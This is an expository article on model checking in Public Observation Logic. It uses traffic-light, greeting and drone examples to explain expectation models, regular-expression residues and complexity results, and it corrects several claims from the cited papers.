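# Checking whether agents' expectations match what they observe: model checking in Public Observation Logic

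## Knowledge as possible worlds, and what a model checker does

Public Observation Logic (POL) is a formal language for describing what several agents know and how their knowledge changes as they watch events. An agent can be a person, a robot or a program. The agents expect certain sequences of events in each situation they consider possible, and they rule out a situation when they see something that doesn't fit it. Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a statement holds in a given mathematical model. *On Verifying Expectations and Observations of Intelligent Agents* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two agents watching a farming drone move across a field. A model checker can decide whether one of them, after seeing the drone move right three times, knows that it is looking for water.

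POL takes its possible situations, and the agents' uncertainty about which one they are in, from epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. It writes the sets of event sequences as regular expressions, an existing notation that programmers also use to search text.

### Worlds an agent cannot tell apart

Epistemic logic represents ignorance using possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as the model distinguishes them. An agent who lacks a piece of information cannot tell which of several worlds is the actual one.

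Ghosh (2024), in *Complexity Study of Knowledge and Public Observation*, illustrates this with three agents, A, B and C. Each takes one of three face-down cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3, and looks only at that card. The cards can be dealt in six ways, so there are six worlds. In world 213, A holds card 2, B holds card 1 and C holds card 3. A sees only the 2, so A cannot tell whether the deal is 213 or 231. For each world, the table gives the one other world that each agent cannot rule out.

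| World | A cannot exclude | B cannot exclude | C cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | 132 | 321 | 213 |
| 132 | 123 | 231 | 312 |
| 213 | 231 | 312 | 123 |
| 231 | 213 | 132 | 321 |
| 312 | 321 | 213 | 132 |
| 321 | 312 | 123 | 231 |

An epistemic model consists of a set of worlds, a list of the basic facts true at each world (such as "A holds card 2", written A2), and an indistinguishability relation for each agent. Each relation must be an equivalence relation, which means that the agent cannot tell a world from itself; if it cannot tell s from t, it cannot tell t from s; and if it can tell neither s from t nor t from u, it cannot tell s from u. The relation therefore divides the worlds into separate cells, and the agent cannot tell apart worlds in the same cell. A's cells are {123, 132}, {213, 231} and {312, 321}, one for each card that A might hold.

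Two operators express what agents know:

- K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true at a world s if φ is true at every world in i's cell around s.
- K̂_i φ, "agent i considers φ possible", is true at s if φ is true at one or more worlds in that cell.

Either operator defines the other, since K̂_i φ is the same as ¬K_i ¬φ: considering something possible is not knowing its opposite.

Suppose the actual world is 213. Then K_A A2 is true, because A holds card 2 throughout the cell {213, 231}. K_A B1 is false, because B holds card 3 in world 231, but K̂_A B1 is true. The operators can also be nested, as in K_A ¬K_B A2, "A knows that B does not know that A holds card 2". To evaluate this formula, one checks, for each world in A's cell, whether A holds card 2 in every world that B cannot exclude. At 213, B cannot exclude 312, where A holds card 3. At 231, B cannot exclude 132, where A holds card 1. B therefore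 does not know A2 at either world, so the formula is true. Because every world belongs to its own cell, no agent in such a model can know something false.

### Model checking as a problem

Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula φ is true at a given world s of a finite model M. If it is, we write M, s ⊨ φ. The model is part of the input, so the task does not include finding one that fits reality. In the satisfiability problem, only a formula is given, and the task is to decide whether any model makes it true.

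For plain epistemic logic, an algorithm can evaluate a formula from the inside out. One example is the formula K_B ¬K_A B1, "B knows that A does not know that B holds card 1". The algorithm first marks the worlds where B1 is true, which are 213 and 312. Next it looks for cells of A that consist entirely of marked worlds. There are none, so K_A B1 is false and ¬K_A B1 is true at all six worlds. Every cell of B therefore consists of worlds where ¬K_A B1 is true, so the whole formula is true at all six worlds. The algorithm makes one pass over the model for each operator in the formula, so its running time is roughly proportional to the length of the formula times the size of the model.

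### How a public announcement removes worlds

The card model has no events. Public announcement logic, which Ghosh credits to Plaza, adds one kind of event, in which someone truthfully announces φ to everybody and all agents discard the worlds where φ is false. The facts at the remaining worlds stay the same, and so does each agent's uncertainty between them. The formula [!φ]ψ, "after the announcement of φ, ψ holds", is true at s if either φ is false at s, so that nobody can truthfully announce it, or ψ is true at s in the reduced model.

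Suppose that in world 213 B says aloud, "I do not have card 3." This eliminates worlds 132 and 231 and leaves 123, 213, 312 and 321. A, who could not tell 213 from 231, now knows the whole deal. C holds card 3 and already knew that B did not have it, so C still cannot tell 123 from 213. But A's cell has shrunk to a single world in both cases, so C now knows that A knows the deal. B does not know that A knows the deal, because B cannot exclude 312, where A holds card 3 and has learned nothing from the announcement.

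The result depends on everybody hearing the announcement. In Ghosh's version of the example, B privately tells A which card B holds, and C knows only that B has told A something. All six worlds remain, because C must allow for every message B could have sent. Only A's uncertainty disappears. Logicians handle such private events with dynamic epistemic logic, a more general framework in which a second model describes the agents' uncertainty about the event.

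Behaviour can rule out possible worlds, just as an announcement can. *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics* (Wang, 2010) discusses the muddy children puzzle. Suppose two of three children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees the others' foreheads but not his or her own. There are eight worlds, one for each combination of clean and dirty foreheads. The father says that at least one child is dirty, which leaves seven worlds. He then asks every child who knows that he or she is dirty to step forward, and nobody moves. A single dirty child would have seen two clean foreheads and stepped forward, so this rules out the three worlds with exactly one dirty child. When the father asks again, both dirty children step forward. The children's earlier failure to move was informative only because everyone knew the father's rule.

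Announcements never enlarge a model, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that model checking still takes little computation when a formula contains them. But the initial model can be very large. With n children it has 2ⁿ worlds, which is more than a million for twenty children. Computer scientists call this growth the state explosion problem. In 2010 Wang wrote that it was still a major hurdle to checking complex real systems, even though symbolic methods had handled more than 10²⁰ states in some case studies. These methods represent sets of states compactly instead of listing each state.

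### Regular expressions and finite automata

Observers learn the content of an announcement directly, but what they can learn from a drone's movement depends on which sequences of movements they expected. A model of such observers must contain sets of event sequences. Some of these sets are infinite, but regular expressions give them finite descriptions. Each type of event is a letter, and each sequence of events is a word. For letters a and b, `ab` describes a followed by b, `a+b` describes a choice between them, and `a*` describes any number of a's in a row, including none. The expression `(ab)*` covers the empty word, ab, abab, and so on.

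A finite automaton is a machine for testing whether a word belongs to such a set. It has finitely many states, including a start state and some accepting states, and arrows between states, each labelled with a letter. In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), every state has exactly one outgoing arrow for each letter, so each word traces a single path. In a nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA), a state may have several arrows for the same letter, or none. An NFA accepts a word if at least one of the word's paths ends in an accepting state.

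The expression `(a+b)*a(a+b)` describes the words whose second-to-last letter is a. An NFA for it needs three states: 0 (the start state), 1 and 2 (the accepting state). From 0, both letters lead back to 0, and a also leads to 1. From 1, both letters lead to 2. On the word bab, the set of states the NFA might be in starts as {0}, then becomes {0}, {0, 1} and finally {0, 2}. The last set contains the accepting state, so the NFA accepts bab. On abb, the last set is {0}, so the NFA rejects it.

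A DFA for the same words needs four states, one for each set that can arise: {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 2} and {0, 1, 2}. For the words whose twentieth letter from the end is a, an NFA with 21 states is enough, while a DFA needs 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, because it must keep track of the last twenty letters. In general, as Chakraborty and colleagues recall, every regular expression has an NFA of polynomial size, while building the smallest DFA can take exponential time. A program can avoid this exponential growth by storing the NFA and updating its set of possible states after each letter.

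### What "hard" and "complete" mean

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the input grows. A bound is polynomial if it is a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³, and not, for instance, 2ⁿ. The following terms are enough for POL model checking:

- P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a polynomial number of steps.
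- NP is the class of problems for which every yes-answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in a polynomial number of steps.
- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- A problem is hard for a class if a polynomial-time translation exists from every problem in the class to this one.
- A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and also belongs to it.

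The standard NP-complete problem is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a propositional formula true, and the certificate is that assignment. Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Model checking for plain epistemic logic is P-complete. It stays in P with public announcements but becomes PSPACE-complete with private events.

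A proof that a problem is NP-hard rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P ≠ NP, and a proof of PSPACE-hardness does so only if P ≠ PSPACE. Ghosh's 2024 thesis lists P versus NP as a big open problem, and it is still open. Since PSPACE contains NP, a proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P ≠ PSPACE. Hardness also concerns only the worst inputs, and many others may be easy.

### From protocol change to Public Observation Logic

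POL grew out of research on protocols, rules that fix which sequences of events may occur. Wang's thesis starts from the idea that an action often informs people only because they know the rule behind it. For example, Häagen-Dazs's Chinese slogan tells a man who loves a woman to take her there for ice cream. Buying the ice cream then reveals love, but only to somebody who knows the rule. Wang designed logics with an operator for announcing a protocol, so that the purchase becomes informative only after the announcement. Wang (2011) presented this subject in *Reasoning about Protocol Change and Knowledge* at the Indian Conference on Logic and Its Applications in Delhi.

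In that framework everyone knows which protocol is in force. *Hidden Protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) drops this assumption by attaching the expected event sequences to individual worlds, so that an agent can be unsure about the protocol just as it can be unsure about a card. It introduces POL as a logic for reasoning about such models. The update resembles a public announcement, except that agents delete the worlds in which they would not have expected what they observed. The article, published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2014, contains the definitions and worked examples but leaves a complexity analysis to future work.

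Chakraborty and colleagues proved in 2022 that model checking for POL is PSPACE-complete, with lower complexity for restricted formulas. In *Reasoning about Knowledge on Regular Expressions is 2EXPTIME-complete*, Ghosh, Ghosh and Schwarzentruber (2025) proved that satisfiability for POL is 2EXPTIME-complete. Since 2EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time, is provably larger than P, satisfiability has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

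## Worlds that carry expectations, and how an observation removes them

POL assigns each possible world the sequences of events that may occur there. An event such as a green light can then remove worlds without any announcement.

### What an expectation model contains

An expectation model M = (S, ∼, V, Exp) is an epistemic model, with worlds S, indistinguishability relations ∼ and facts V, together with a function Exp that assigns a regular expression to every world. The expression Exp(s) describes the expectation at s, which is the nonempty set of event sequences that may occur there. An observation is a finite sequence of events that all the agents see, written as a word.

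Chakraborty and colleagues use the example of a traveller who is driving from Switzerland to France and does not know whether she has crossed the border. She watches the traffic lights, and the letters g, a and r stand for green, amber and red. The model has two worlds, which she cannot tell apart:

- In world s she is in France (the fact f is true), and the expectation is `(g*ar*)*`.
- In world t she is not in France (f is false), and the expectation is `(g*ar*a)*`.

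In both worlds, some greens come first, then one amber, then some reds. In s the cycle then restarts, while in t it restarts after another amber.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues treat ordinary epistemic models as the special case in which every world has the expectation Σ*, which contains all finite sequences over the alphabet Σ. Every world then allows every sequence, so no observation removes a world.

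### What is left of an expectation

After the traveller has seen some lights, her expectation concerns only what can still follow. The residue π\w of an expectation π after an observation w contains every word v such that w followed by v belongs to π. For example, if π is `ab+ac`, the residue after a is `b+c`.

A program can compute residues directly from the expression, one letter at a time. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues take the rules from Brzozowski's 1964 work on derivatives of regular expressions. The rules use two extra symbols, ε for the empty word and ∅ for the set that contains no words. In the table, x is the observed letter, and π and ρ are any expressions.

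| Expression | Residue after x |
|---|---|
| ∅, ε, or any letter other than x | ∅ |
| x | ε |
| π+ρ | π\x + ρ\x |
| πρ | (π\x)ρ, and also ρ\x if π contains the empty word |
| π* | (π\x)π* |

The rule for πρ has two parts because x may be the first letter of a word from π or, if π contributes nothing, of a word from ρ. In the rule for π*, x begins one repetition of π, so the rest of that repetition must follow, and then any number of new ones. For a longer observation, the program applies the rules one letter at a time, starting with the first and using the result of each step in the next. It simplifies as it goes, replacing ∅π with ∅, and both επ and ∅+π with π.

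By the rule for π*, the residue of the French expectation `(g*ar*)*` after the letter g is whatever remains of one cycle `g*ar*`, followed by the whole expression again. A g leaves `g*` unchanged, so the rest of the cycle is still `g*ar*` and the residue is `g*ar*(g*ar*)*`. The letter a cannot begin `g*`, but `g*` contains the empty word, so a can match the amber that comes next, leaving `r*(g*ar*)*`. The table continues the calculation for the observation garga in both worlds.

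| Observed so far | Residue in s (France) | Residue in t (not France) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | `(g*ar*)*` | `(g*ar*a)*` |
| g | `g*ar*(g*ar*)*` | `g*ar*a(g*ar*a)*` |
| ga | `r*(g*ar*)*` | `r*a(g*ar*a)*` |
| gar | `r*(g*ar*)*` | `r*a(g*ar*a)*` |
| garg | `g*ar*(g*ar*)*` | ∅ |
| garga | `r*(g*ar*)*` | ∅ |

The two worlds first differ at the fourth letter. After gar, a French light may turn green, because `r*` can match zero further reds and a new cycle can begin. In t, an amber must come before the next green, so the residue after g is ∅. Once a residue is ∅, it stays ∅ whatever follows.

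The residues after ga and gar are the same, because observing red after ga does not change what may come next. Every regular expression has only finitely many different residues, and the general checking algorithm uses this by storing each residue as a set of automaton states.

Applying the rules also reveals a misprint. Chakraborty and colleagues give the residue of `(g*ar*a)*` after garaga as `r*(g*ar*a)*`, and Ghosh repeats this in his thesis. The correct residue is `r*a(g*ar*a)*`. The printed version contains the empty word, which would make garaga a complete sequence in t, but the second cycle in garaga still lacks its closing amber.

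### Which worlds survive

A world s survives an observation w if the residue Exp(s)\w is not ∅, which means that w is the beginning or the whole of some sequence expected at s.

In the traffic model, gar is complete in France, so the residue there contains the empty word. In t, gar is incomplete because the second amber has yet to come. Both worlds still survive. This is the right result, because a traveller outside France who has seen green, amber and red has seen nothing unusual. If survival required a complete match, a single green light would remove both worlds, since neither expectation contains the word g.

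The farming drone example works the same way. In one possible world of that model, the drone patrols in clockwise squares, moving right, down, left and up, with at least one step in each direction. Three moves to the right can begin such a square, so observing them does not remove this world. An agent who considers patrolling possible therefore does not yet know that the drone is looking for water.

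POL takes no account of whether a sequence is complete. Suppose two worlds have the same facts, but one has the expectation `xy` and the other `x+xy`. In both, the agents can observe nothing, x, or x and then y, so the two expectations have the same effect. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues overlook this in one proof, which treats an observation as possible only if it is a complete expected sequence. The proposition they are proving implies that two finite models satisfying the same POL formulas have identical expectations at corresponding worlds. Two one-world models with the same facts and the expectations `xy` and `x+xy` are a counterexample. The proposition becomes correct if it compares the beginnings of expected sequences instead.

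### The updated model

The updated model M|w is the model after the agents have observed w. It differs from M in two ways:

- Only the worlds that survive w remain.
- The expectation at each remaining world is its residue, Exp(s)\w.

Everything else stays the same, as after a public announcement. Updating with gar and then with ga gives the same model as updating once with garga.

After garga, the updated traffic model contains only s, where f is true and the expectation is now `r*(g*ar*)*`. The traveller's cell has shrunk to {s}, so she knows that she is in France, as she already did after garg.

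In a model with several agents, the same observation can inform one agent and not another. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a sender and a receiver who have agreed on a code in which the message m means that somebody has made a certain decision and m′ means that nobody has. An attacker who sees the messages does not know whether such an agreement exists. The model has four worlds, and d stands for "the decision has been made".

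| World | Fact | Expectation | Is there a code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | d | `m` | yes |
| t | not d | `m′` | yes |
| u | d | `m+m′` | no |
| v | not d | `m+m′` | no |

The receiver cannot tell s from t, or u from v, but knows whether there is a code. The attacker cannot tell any of the four worlds apart. Suppose s is the actual world and the sender sends m. This removes t, the only world where m cannot occur. The receiver's cell shrinks from {s, t} to {s}, so the receiver knows d. The attacker still cannot exclude v, where nobody has made the decision and m is just a message. The worlds s and u have the same facts and differ only in their expectations, and that difference represents the attacker's uncertainty about the code.

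### Why the traveller can never learn that she is outside France

Chakraborty and colleagues introduce the traffic example with an informal remark that is not true in their model: a traveller who observes the pattern `(g*ar*a)*` would know that she is not in France. Ghosh repeats the remark in his thesis.

She could learn that she is outside France only from an observation that removes s and leaves t. No such observation exists, because every word of `(g*ar*a)*` is also a word of `(g*ar*)*`. Outside France, a cycle is any number of greens, an amber, any number of reds and another amber. In France, the same lights can be two cycles. The first ends with the reds, and the second is the last amber alone, which the French expectation permits because a star allows zero repetitions. For example, `gara` splits into `gar` and `a`.

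Any beginning of a sequence expected in t is therefore also the beginning of one expected in s, so s survives whenever t does. Requiring complete matches would not help, because the complete sequences of t are also complete in s. Seeing more lights would not help either. A real driver who had seen amber follow red at fifty traffic lights in a row would conclude that she was not in France, but an update removes only worlds where the observation is impossible, not those where it is merely unlikely. The error does not affect the complexity results or the formulas that Chakraborty and colleagues evaluate in this model.

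The remark becomes true if every cycle must contain at least one green and at least one red. The expression for "at least one g" is `gg*`, so the new expectations are `(gg*arr*)*` in s and `(gg*arr*a)*` in t. After gar, the residues are:

- in s, `r*(gg*arr*)*`
- in t, `r*a(gg*arr*a)*`

If the next light is amber, the residue in s is ∅, because after the reds a French light can only turn green. In t the amber completes the cycle, and the residue is the full expectation `(gg*arr*a)*` again. So observing `gara` removes s, and the traveller knows that she is not in France. If the next light is green, the observation removes t instead, and she knows that she is in France.

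### Choosing expectations that tell worlds apart

The repaired model still assumes that the traveller starts watching at the beginning of a cycle. If she arrives while the light is red, the first letter she observes is r, which neither expectation allows.

The original model has a worse problem with late arrivals. Suppose she is outside France and reaches a light during the amber just before green, so she sees ag. In the original model this removes t, where an amber at the start of a cycle cannot lead straight to green, but leaves s, because a French cycle may contain no reds. She then "knows" that she is in France, which is false. In POL an agent cannot know something false at the actual world of the model, but this guarantee does not help if the expectation at that world omits something that can really happen there, because the update then deletes the actual world.

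One can allow for any starting point by putting the possible remainders of an unfinished cycle in front of the repeated part:

- in s, `(ε+arr*+rr*)(gg*arr*)*`
- in t, `(ε+arr*a+rr*a+a)(gg*arr*a)*`

The table gives the worlds that survive various observations in the three versions of the model.

| Observation | Original | At least one green and red | Also any starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| gar | s, t | s, t | s, t |
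| garg | s | s | s |
| gara | s, t | t | t |
| ag | s | none | t |
| r | none | none | s, t |
| rg | none | none | s |
| ra | none | none | t |

In the last version, the traveller only needs to see what follows a red light. When she observes ag, she concludes that she is not in France, whereas in the original model she wrongly concluded that she was.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues introduced expectation models with an example that has the same asymmetry as the original traffic lights. People in the Netherlands often greet each other with three kisses, left, right and left, while in the rest of Europe two are more usual. An observer wonders whether Simon is "Dutch-related". A third kiss removes the world where he is not, but nothing can remove the world where he is, because left-right is the beginning of left-right-left. A person watching would notice that no third kiss came, but the model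 doesn't count the missing kiss as an event.

The remedy is to add a letter for the end of the greeting, such as Simon stepping back. If he steps back after two kisses, the observer can then rule out the Dutch world. Ghosh's thesis has a similar example, in which a cleaning robot blinks a flag when it stops.

An agent in t can rule out s by observation only if some initial sequence of observations is possible in t but not in s. To rule out t when in s, the agent needs an initial sequence that is possible in s but not in t. A modeller who wants the agent to be able to identify the actual world in either case has to check both conditions, which a program can do by comparing automata for the two sets of initial sequences.

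Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a surveillance drone that flies along the border between two hostile territories and must work out from the vegetation which one it is over. With s, p, c, l and f for spruce, pine, cedar, larch and fir, the expectations are `(s*p*cf*)*` over its own territory and `(s*p*lf*)*` over the other. Each cycle contains a cedar in its own territory and a larch in the other, so the first cedar or larch identifies the territory. While the drone sees only spruces followed by pines, it remains uncertain.

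### Observations that fit no world

Some observations remove every world. In the original traffic model, this happens if the first light is red, because no cycle in either world can start with red. The same happens with the surveillance drone if it sees a pine and then a spruce before any cedar or larch, since both expectations put the spruces first.

The update then leaves no worlds. An expectation model must have at least one, so the result is no longer a model, and what the traveller knows is undefined. POL's observation operators avoid such cases by considering only observations that the current world allows. But a robot using the model while operating can still make an observation that no world allows, and the logic does not determine what it should conclude. Later observations do not help, because an update never restores a world.

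Public Observation Logic lacks belief revision, by which an agent gives up an earlier conclusion when the evidence contradicts it. Other logics that eliminate worlds have the same difficulty. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who believes that she locked her office door until Bob tells her that it was open. The initial model has an open-door world and a locked-door world, but Alice considers only the locked-door world possible. Updating with Bob's statement removes that world. The open-door world remains, but in it Alice considers no world possible. Since an agent believes whatever is true at all the worlds she considers possible, Alice now believes everything, including that the door was open and that it was not.

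In POL, an agent in a surviving world cannot have such contradictory knowledge, because the agent considers at least that world possible. Instead, the failure occurs when an observation removes the actual world and leaves the agent with a false conclusion, as with ag, or when it removes every world.

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a paper on the logic of lying, describes two ways an agent can keep its beliefs consistent when news contradicts them. It can reject the news, or it can accept the news and give up the conflicting beliefs. A traveller who rejected the news would go on as if she had not seen the red light.

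For the second course, the usual tool is a plausibility model, which ranks the worlds from more to less plausible. An agent believes what is true at the most plausible worlds, and surprising news changes the ranking without removing any worlds. In Alice's case, the open-door world moves ahead of the locked-door world. Belardinelli and Zhang point out that these models cannot represent an agent who is mistaken about her own beliefs, or Alice suspending judgement after Bob tells her only that the door *might* be open. Their proposal handles this by adding worlds to those the agent considers possible.

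POL has no counterpart to either course. van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest a version for belief instead of knowledge as future work.

Within POL, a modeller can keep the model from becoming empty by adding two worlds with the expectation Σ*, one where f is true and one where it is false. No observation can remove them. But if the traveller cannot tell these worlds from the others, she can never know whether she is in France. Similarly, the attacker in the message example learns nothing from m because two of the worlds he considers possible allow either message.

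## Questions about what agents will know after an observation

The updated model M|w describes the situation after a single observation w. Many questions concern a whole set of observations, for example whether some sequence of moves would let a watching agent know what a drone is looking for. POL formulas express such questions by combining the knowledge operators with the observation operators [π] ("after every observation in π") and ⟨π⟩ ("after some observation in π").

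### The formulas and when they are true

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define the formulas of POL by this grammar:

φ ::= ⊤ | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | K_i φ | [π]φ

The vertical bars separate the forms that a formula can take. The formula ⊤ is always true, p is any basic fact, i is any agent, and π is any regular expression over the alphabet of events. Everything else is an abbreviation. The formula ⊥, which is always false, is short for ¬⊤, and ⟨π⟩φ is short for ¬[π]¬φ. Ghosh and colleagues instead start from K̂_i and ⟨π⟩ and define K_i and [π] from them, which gives the same language.

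Facts, ¬, ∧ and K_i work as in plain epistemic logic. The observation operators have these truth conditions at a world s of a model M:

- [π]φ is true at s if, for every word w of π that s survives, φ is true at s in M|w.
- ⟨π⟩φ is true at s if, for at least one word w of π that s survives, φ is true at s in M|w. Such a w is a witness word for the formula.

The word w must be a complete word of π, but it only has to be a prefix of a sequence expected at s. In the greeting example, let l and r be kisses on the left and right cheek, so that the expectation is `lrl` in the Dutch world and `lr` in the other. Then ⟨lr⟩⊤ is true in the Dutch world, because lr is a prefix of lrl. But [lrl]φ only concerns whether φ holds after the third kiss. To ask whether φ holds throughout the greeting, we need [ε+l+lr+lrl]φ.

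Operators can be nested, so one formula can describe how an agent's knowledge changes as events unfold. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give the example [lr](¬K_1 p ∧ [l]K_1 p), where p is the fact that Simon is Dutch-related and 1 is the observer. It says that the observer does not know p after two kisses but does after a third. This is true in the Dutch world, since only the third kiss rules out the other world.

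The set π can also be infinite. If Σ is the alphabet and x is an event, [Σ*xΣ*]K_i φ means that agent i knows φ after any observation that contains x. For the surveillance drone, [Σ*cΣ*]K_drone own is true when the drone is over its own territory, since one cedar (c) is enough to identify that territory.

### Whether an observation can occur

The plainest formulas test only whether events fit expectations:

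- ⟨w⟩⊤ is true at s if s survives w, so it means that the current world allows w.
- [w]⊥ is true at s if s does not allow w. Since ⊥ is false in every model, the formula can be true only if there is no updated model in which to evaluate it at s.
- K_i⟨w⟩⊤ is true at s if every world in i's cell allows w, so it means that i knows that w can occur.

The table applies these formulas to the message example, where d means that somebody has made the decision. A code fixes the message as m in s and as m′ in t, while either message is possible in u and v. The receiver R knows whether there is a code, but the attacker A does not.

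| World | Is d true? | ⟨m⟩⊤ | [m]⊥ | K_R⟨m⟩⊤ | K_A⟨m⟩⊤ | [m]d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | yes | true | false | false | false | true |
| t | no | false | true | false | false | true |
| u | yes | true | false | true | false | true |
| v | no | true | false | true | false | false |

At s the receiver knows the code but does not know that m can occur, because in t, which the receiver cannot rule out, the sender must send m′. The receiver also does not know that m cannot occur (K_R[m]⊥ is false at s), because s itself allows m. At u the receiver knows that m can occur, because without a code either message is possible.

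### Formulas that are true because nothing can happen

The last column of the table shows that [m]d, "after every observation of m, d holds", is true at t, even though nobody has made the decision there. The world t does not allow m, so there is no observation of m after which d would have to hold. For the same reason, [m]φ is vacuously true at t for every φ, including ¬d.

Without this convention, POL could not express how an agent learns by elimination. For a single word w, ⟨w⟩K_i φ is equivalent to ⟨w⟩⊤ ∧ K_i[w]φ, which means that i will know φ after w if w can occur and i already knows that φ will hold if w occurs. At s, the receiver knows [m]d before any message arrives, because [m]d is true both at s, where d is true, and at t, where m cannot occur. If [m]d counted as false at t, the receiver would not know it, although the receiver does learn from m that somebody has made the decision.

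The same convention can mislead a user who is checking a system. Suppose she wants to know whether the attacker stays ignorant if the sender sends m twice, and checks [mm]¬K_A d. This formula is true at every world, but so is [mm]K_A d, because each expectation in the model contains only single messages, so she has learned nothing about secrecy. To test secrecy, she has to let the sender repeat messages, for example by changing the expectations to `mm*` in s, `m′m′*` in t, and `(m+m′)(m+m′)*` in u and v. The formula [mm]¬K_A d is still true at s, but now because v, where d is false, remains after the observation mm and the attacker cannot exclude it.

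Engineers who check hardware and software have long had this problem. *How Vacuous is Vacuous?* gives the example of a system that never sends any requests, where the property that an acknowledgment follows every request still holds. A model checker typically produces a counterexample when a property fails but gives no further information when it holds. In 1997, researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa reported that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always indicated a real problem in the design, the specification or its environment. Later experience was more mixed. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which the people doing the verification did not regard every vacuity as a problem.

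In POL, a user can rule out a completely vacuous result by checking ⟨π⟩⊤ together with [π]φ. This is enough when π is a single word. When π is a larger set, ⟨π⟩⊤ shows only that the world allows at least one of its words, and the rest may be impossible.

### The farming drone

Chakraborty and colleagues illustrate POL's questions with the farming drone, which moves over a grid while agents a and b watch each step. The letters R, L, U and D stand for steps right, left, up and down.

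| World | What the drone is doing | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| s | seeking water | `(R+U)*(D+L+ε)(R+U)*` |
| t | seeking power | `(L+D)*(U+R+ε)(L+D)*` |
| u | patrolling in clockwise squares | `(RR*DD*LL*UU*)*` |

Water lies up and to the right, and the power supply lies down and to the left. The drone may take one step in a wrong direction on the way to either.

Agent a cannot tell any of the three worlds apart. Agent b cannot tell s from t but can tell both from u, so b knows whether the drone is patrolling. Each agent opens a valve when it knows the drone is seeking water, and prepares the power supply when it knows the drone is seeking power.

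One can decide which worlds survive an observation by counting steps:

- s survives if at most one step is down or left.
- t survives if at most one step is up or right.
- u survives if the steps begin a series of clockwise squares, starting with a step to the right.

Suppose the drone is seeking water, so s is the actual world. The table covers every observation of up to two steps that s allows, and two longer ones.

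| Observation | Surviving worlds | Does a know "water"? | Does b know "water"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, or R | s, t, u | no | no |
| U, D or L | s, t | no | no |
| RR | s, u | no | yes |
| UU, UR or RU | s | yes | yes |
| RD | s, t, u | no | no |
| RL, UD, UL, DR, DU, LR or LU | s, t | no | no |
| RRR or RRD | s, u | no | yes |

### Plans for the drone

Chakraborty and colleagues use the model to show how POL can express problems of epistemic planning, the search for a sequence of actions after which agents know, or do not know, certain things. In a formula ⟨π⟩φ, π describes the sequences to search, and a witness word is a plan that works. The formula is true if the world allows such a plan, whether or not the drone will follow it.

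Their five questions also differ in how much computation they take to check. Here Σ stands for `R+D+L+U`, any single step, and an exponent gives the number of repetitions. The table gives the answers at s, worked out from the printed expectations.

| Question | Formula | Answer at s |
|---|---|---|
| Does a know "water" after RRR? | ⟨RRR⟩K_a water | no |
| Is there a plan after which b knows "water" but a still considers patrolling possible? | ⟨Σ*⟩(K_b water ∧ K̂_a patrol) | yes |
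| Is there such a plan with at most four steps? | ⟨(Σ+ε)⁴⟩(K_b water ∧ K̂_a patrol) | yes |
| Is it impossible for a to know "water" after two steps, but possible after three? | [Σ²]¬K_a water ∧ ⟨Σ³⟩K_a water | no |
| Is it impossible for a to know "water" after only down and left steps, but possible if the drone may take any steps? | [(D+L)*]¬K_a water ∧ ⟨Σ*⟩K_a water | yes |

**A fixed plan.** The patrol world is still possible after RRR, so a does not open the valve. More steps to the right do not help, because a long side of a square looks the same as a straight flight towards water. The formula [R*]¬K_a water is therefore true at s. The expectations do not include the edge of the field, which would eventually force a real drone to turn.

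**The existence of a plan.** The plan RR is enough. The two steps to the right remove t, so b, who already knew that the drone was not patrolling, now knows that it is seeking water. The patrol world remains, so a still considers patrolling possible and does not know what the drone is doing. But b knows what the drone is doing in each of the two remaining worlds, so a has learned that b knows.

Every plan that answers this question has at least two steps to the right, optionally followed by one step down. The steps must begin a clockwise square for a to consider patrolling possible. The drone needs two steps to the right to remove t, and it can take only one step down because a drone seeking water could not follow that with another step down or a step left.

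**A plan of bounded length.** The expression `(Σ+ε)⁴` covers all sequences of up to four steps, because each of its four positions holds either a step or nothing. Exactly five of these sequences are witness words: RR, RRR, RRRR, RRD and RRRD.

A user who wants a guarantee that an agent will find out, whatever the drone does, has to use [π] instead of ⟨π⟩. The formula [Σ³]K_b water is true at s. A drone seeking water takes at most one step down or left, so at least two of any three steps go up or right, which removes t. Two steps are not enough, since t remains after RD. Agent a has no such guarantee for any number of steps, because the drone may keep flying to the right.

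### The two-step example fails

Chakraborty and colleagues state that two or fewer steps cannot be enough for agent a to learn that the drone is seeking water, but three can. This is wrong in their model, where two steps can be enough. Observing UU rules out the power world, which allows only one step up or right, and the patrol world, where a patrol starts with a step to the right. Only s remains, so a knows "water". UR and RU have the same effect.

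The printed formula covers exactly two steps, while the accompanying sentence also includes shorter sequences. The claim fails on both readings because it already fails for exactly two steps. The figure doesn't resolve the problem, because it matches the text. It shows agent a unsure among all three worlds and agent b unsure only between water and power, and its expectations fit the verbal description of one wrong step. Ghosh repeats the example unchanged in his thesis.

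Letting the patrol begin anywhere in its square would not make the claim true. The patrol world would then remain after UU and UR, but not after RU, since a clockwise patrol never goes up immediately after going right. The claim becomes true if a drone seeking power may make two wrong steps instead of one. Then no two-step observation removes t, and UUU removes both t and u. The answers to the other four questions stay the same, although the shortest plan that informs b but not a becomes RRR.

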